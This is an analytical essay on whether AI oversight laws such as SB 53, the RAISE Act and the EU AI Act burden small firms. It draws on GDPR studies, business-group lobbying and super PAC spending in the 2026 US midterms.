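People who argue that technology rules hurt small firms usually cite Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, with only minor exemptions for small ones.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside suppliers that websites use for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Soon after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. These changes had faded overall by the end of 2018 but lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

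*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, estimates that the regulation drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. The fall in entry matters more than the lost apps, many of which had few users, because nobody can tell in advance which new app will succeed. Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared companies worldwide by how much they sold to Europe. They estimated that the GDPR cut exposed companies' profits by 8% on average and by nearly twice as much at small technology firms, while large ones were relatively unaffected.

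These findings are a reasonable warning about the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, which also apply directly to small firms. They are much less relevant to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because almost no small firm trains a model with 10^26 operations.

The websites' behaviour suggests that those laws could affect small firms indirectly. A website that couldn't check whether a small supplier followed the GDPR could keep Google as the safer choice. Similarly, a bank might buy AI only from companies with a published safety framework, even though the law doesn't require one from smaller developers. Peltz and Lawrence (2025), in *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, tell New York businesses to expect such effects through checks on vendors. An exempt firm might then have to write a framework anyway to win the contract.

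### Three kinds of small firm

Small firms that train AI models have the most to lose from badly designed oversight. The current thresholds exempt most of them, but a rule requiring government approval before release could add months to a project with only eighteen months of funding. Small firms may also build on open-weight models, so a rule that leads a large company to stop publishing its models can also hurt them.

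A small firm that builds products on someone else's model has reason to support oversight of the model's maker, but it would oppose detailed duties on its own product. A contract-review company, for example, can't inspect the model it rents, and its customers will blame it for mistakes. Testing and incident reports from the model's maker give it information it could not afford to produce itself. In November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy wanted makers of foundation models to regulate themselves, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a federation of small technology firms, supported binding duties for the largest ones. It worried that compliance would otherwise fall on the small companies that build on those models.

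Most small firms use AI tools but don't build them, so frontier rules affect them mainly through prices and delays. If Anthropic spent $50 million on compliance in nine months and passed all of it on, it would have to raise prices by about 0.15%. The design studio's $2 fee per job would rise by a third of a cent. Delay could cost more. If testing held back a model for two months, and that model would save the studio another $10 a job, a studio with 20 jobs a month would miss $400 of savings, though competition would have passed some of that on to clients. Some laws also place duties directly on firms that use AI for decisions such as hiring, and these are more likely to worry a shop owner than rules on testing models for biological weapons risks.

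### What business groups ask for

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, took members of its Small Business Council to Congress in autumn 2026. Its *Small Businesses Take AI Wins to Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that they described how AI helps them, including one member who had used it to turn a scanned shipping document into a spreadsheet in a minute instead of an hour. They asked for one national framework instead of 50 sets of state rules.

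The Chamber's survey, *Empowering Small Business* (2026), found that 66% of small businesses use AI, up from 23% in 2023. Six in ten worry about litigation and compliance costs from differing state laws on privacy and AI. Among AI users, 78% said that limiting their access would slow their growth. These findings don't show that small businesses oppose testing frontier models or having AI suppliers report accidents.

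The Connected Commerce Council also presents itself as a voice for small business. In *AI at Work*, it asks for rules in proportion to risk, flexible regulation, accessible compliance guidance, protection for small firms' use of AI tools and a national law that overrides state AI laws. American news reports in 2022 identified Google and Amazon as its funders. The page doesn't mention this funding, but it features a shop that uses AI from both companies. The council's requests may well suit small firms, but they also suit Google and Amazon, which would otherwise have to follow each state's rules.

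In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), the venture investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz argue that large companies use regulation to protect themselves from startups. They have a direct interest in those startups, but the firm they founded, Andreessen Horowitz, has also invested in OpenAI, so it doesn't speak only for small companies. According to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), the campaign network that Andreessen and Horowitz fund favours one federal law in place of state laws, arguing that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China.

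### AI companies on both sides

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required safety plans and made developers liable for some disasters, but only for models that cost more than $100 million to train, or expensive adaptations of them. Although this would have exempted the smallest developers, startup investors opposed the bill too, partly because they feared that liability would stop companies such as Meta from releasing open models.

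Anthropic objected to the first version of the bill, then judged that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing (2026) calls far weaker in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*. Lansing also cites a *Politico* report that Anthropic has been quietly promoting its own federal bill, which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people.

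Companies that sell shares in the United States must warn investors about their risks, and Anthropic's filing lists its politics as one. It says the company's positions could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the listed risks include investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa problems for staff. Anthropic still expects to continue its political work.

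Anthropic also acknowledges in the filing, as Lansing quotes it, that the rules it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors". If that is right, Anthropic is not simply raising its rivals' costs. But lawyers list almost every imaginable harm in a risk section because investors can sue over an omission, so the sentence shows that slower growth is possible, not that Anthropic expects it. Anthropic also doesn't volunteer for every competitive disadvantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will slow the development of more capable models only if the whole industry does.

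A law requiring AI companies to test their models and publish the results would add little cost for a company that already does both, and more for a less careful rival. Anthropic's position could reflect a desire for that advantage, sincere concern about safety, or both. The rivals that would pay more, however, are mostly other very large companies.

### Money and results in the 2026 midterms

The two sides also fought through super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited money but may not coordinate with candidates. Gage puts their spending on the 2026 congressional elections at $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million from groups that wanted lighter regulation and $44.4 million from groups that wanted stronger rules. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million.

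Leading the Future is the main network for lighter regulation. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First is the largest network for stronger rules, and Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm. A few donors with a lot at stake paid for much of the campaign on both sides, as Olson would have expected. His theory fits less well with the donations from teachers' unions and employees of AI companies, who funded groups that attacked candidates close to the industry. Some of those employees stand to lose money if regulation slows their employers.

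None of the main donors Gage lists is a small-business association. Two Meta committees holding $65 million were still dormant by mid-2026, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) cites an analysis by *The Intercept* that found the two networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) supporting or opposing Bores. Leading the Future opposed Bores, and he lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

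Leading the Future's overall record depends on which races are counted. CNBC reported during the primaries that 25 of the 28 candidates it backed had won theirs. But a group can raise its success rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this for the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network, which won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and 10 of 18 competitive ones. Gage reports that Leading the Future lost all three of its competitive general-election races. The largest was for South Carolina's Senate seat, on which it spent $4.8 million, according to Stan.

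Public First's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, which suggests that party mattered more than AI money. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, also call AI's effect on the congressional races unclear. They cite a poll in which 56% of voters named AI and data centres as a crucial or major factor, but more voters named other issues.

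The clearer change was in the industry side's behavior before election day. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the network received no new donations in the third quarter and that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. The network even spent $200,000 on a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

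### Is oversight a device of incumbents?

There is little evidence that frontier AI rules are mainly a way to keep small firms out. If they were, the incumbents would have been more united in supporting them. Instead, three of the biggest companies opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI's president helped pay for the campaign against state rules. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also put their heaviest duties on the largest developers and none on a small business that uses a chatbot. The claim is stronger for rules that apply to every firm, as studies of the GDPR show.

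Defenders of capture theory can reply that capture takes time. Stigler was interested in how regulation works once it exists, and a law that starts with a high threshold still creates an office, reporting forms and a group of companies that know the officials. Legislators might later lower the $500 million threshold. Even if they leave it unchanged, it will cover more companies as the industry grows. Large developers could come to accept a costly approval process if it kept new rivals from getting started.

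This argument is a good reason to watch the design of each rule, but it can't show that the present laws protect incumbents. That claim would be more convincing if the rules required approval for developers with little revenue or set technical standards that only one company's methods could meet, or if large developers asked for lower thresholds.

### Would wider gains among small firms build opposition?

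The other claim is that if small firms share more of the gains from AI, they will join the fight against oversight. Members of the Chamber already tell Congress how much AI helps them, and most users fear losing access, but they mainly ask for a single set of rules. Olson also expected firms to stay unorganised when gains are spread this thinly, at a few hundred dollars a year for each of several million firms. In the Chamber's surveys, small firms' use of AI nearly tripled between 2023 and 2026, while the campaign for lighter regulation ran short of new donors. This is some evidence against the claim, but it isn't conclusive because many other things changed in those years.

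Small firms don't need to organise themselves to campaign against AI oversight, because a company with a lot at stake can pay for the association, the survey and the trip to Washington. The Connected Commerce Council is an example of this. Small-business owners are also more sympathetic witnesses than Google executives, and the more of them gain from AI, the easier it is to find some who will sincerely say so. Wider gains could therefore strengthen a campaign against oversight even if few owners would have started one.

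How far owners would follow such a campaign depends on the law being proposed. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects the new Congress to pass a bill that requires testing and approval for the most powerful models and overrides state laws more narrowly than the FRONTIER Act, an earlier House proposal. A federal law that required testing of frontier models and replaced conflicting state rules for ordinary business uses would give small firms the uniformity they have asked for. Model suppliers would then need a different argument to persuade those firms to oppose it.
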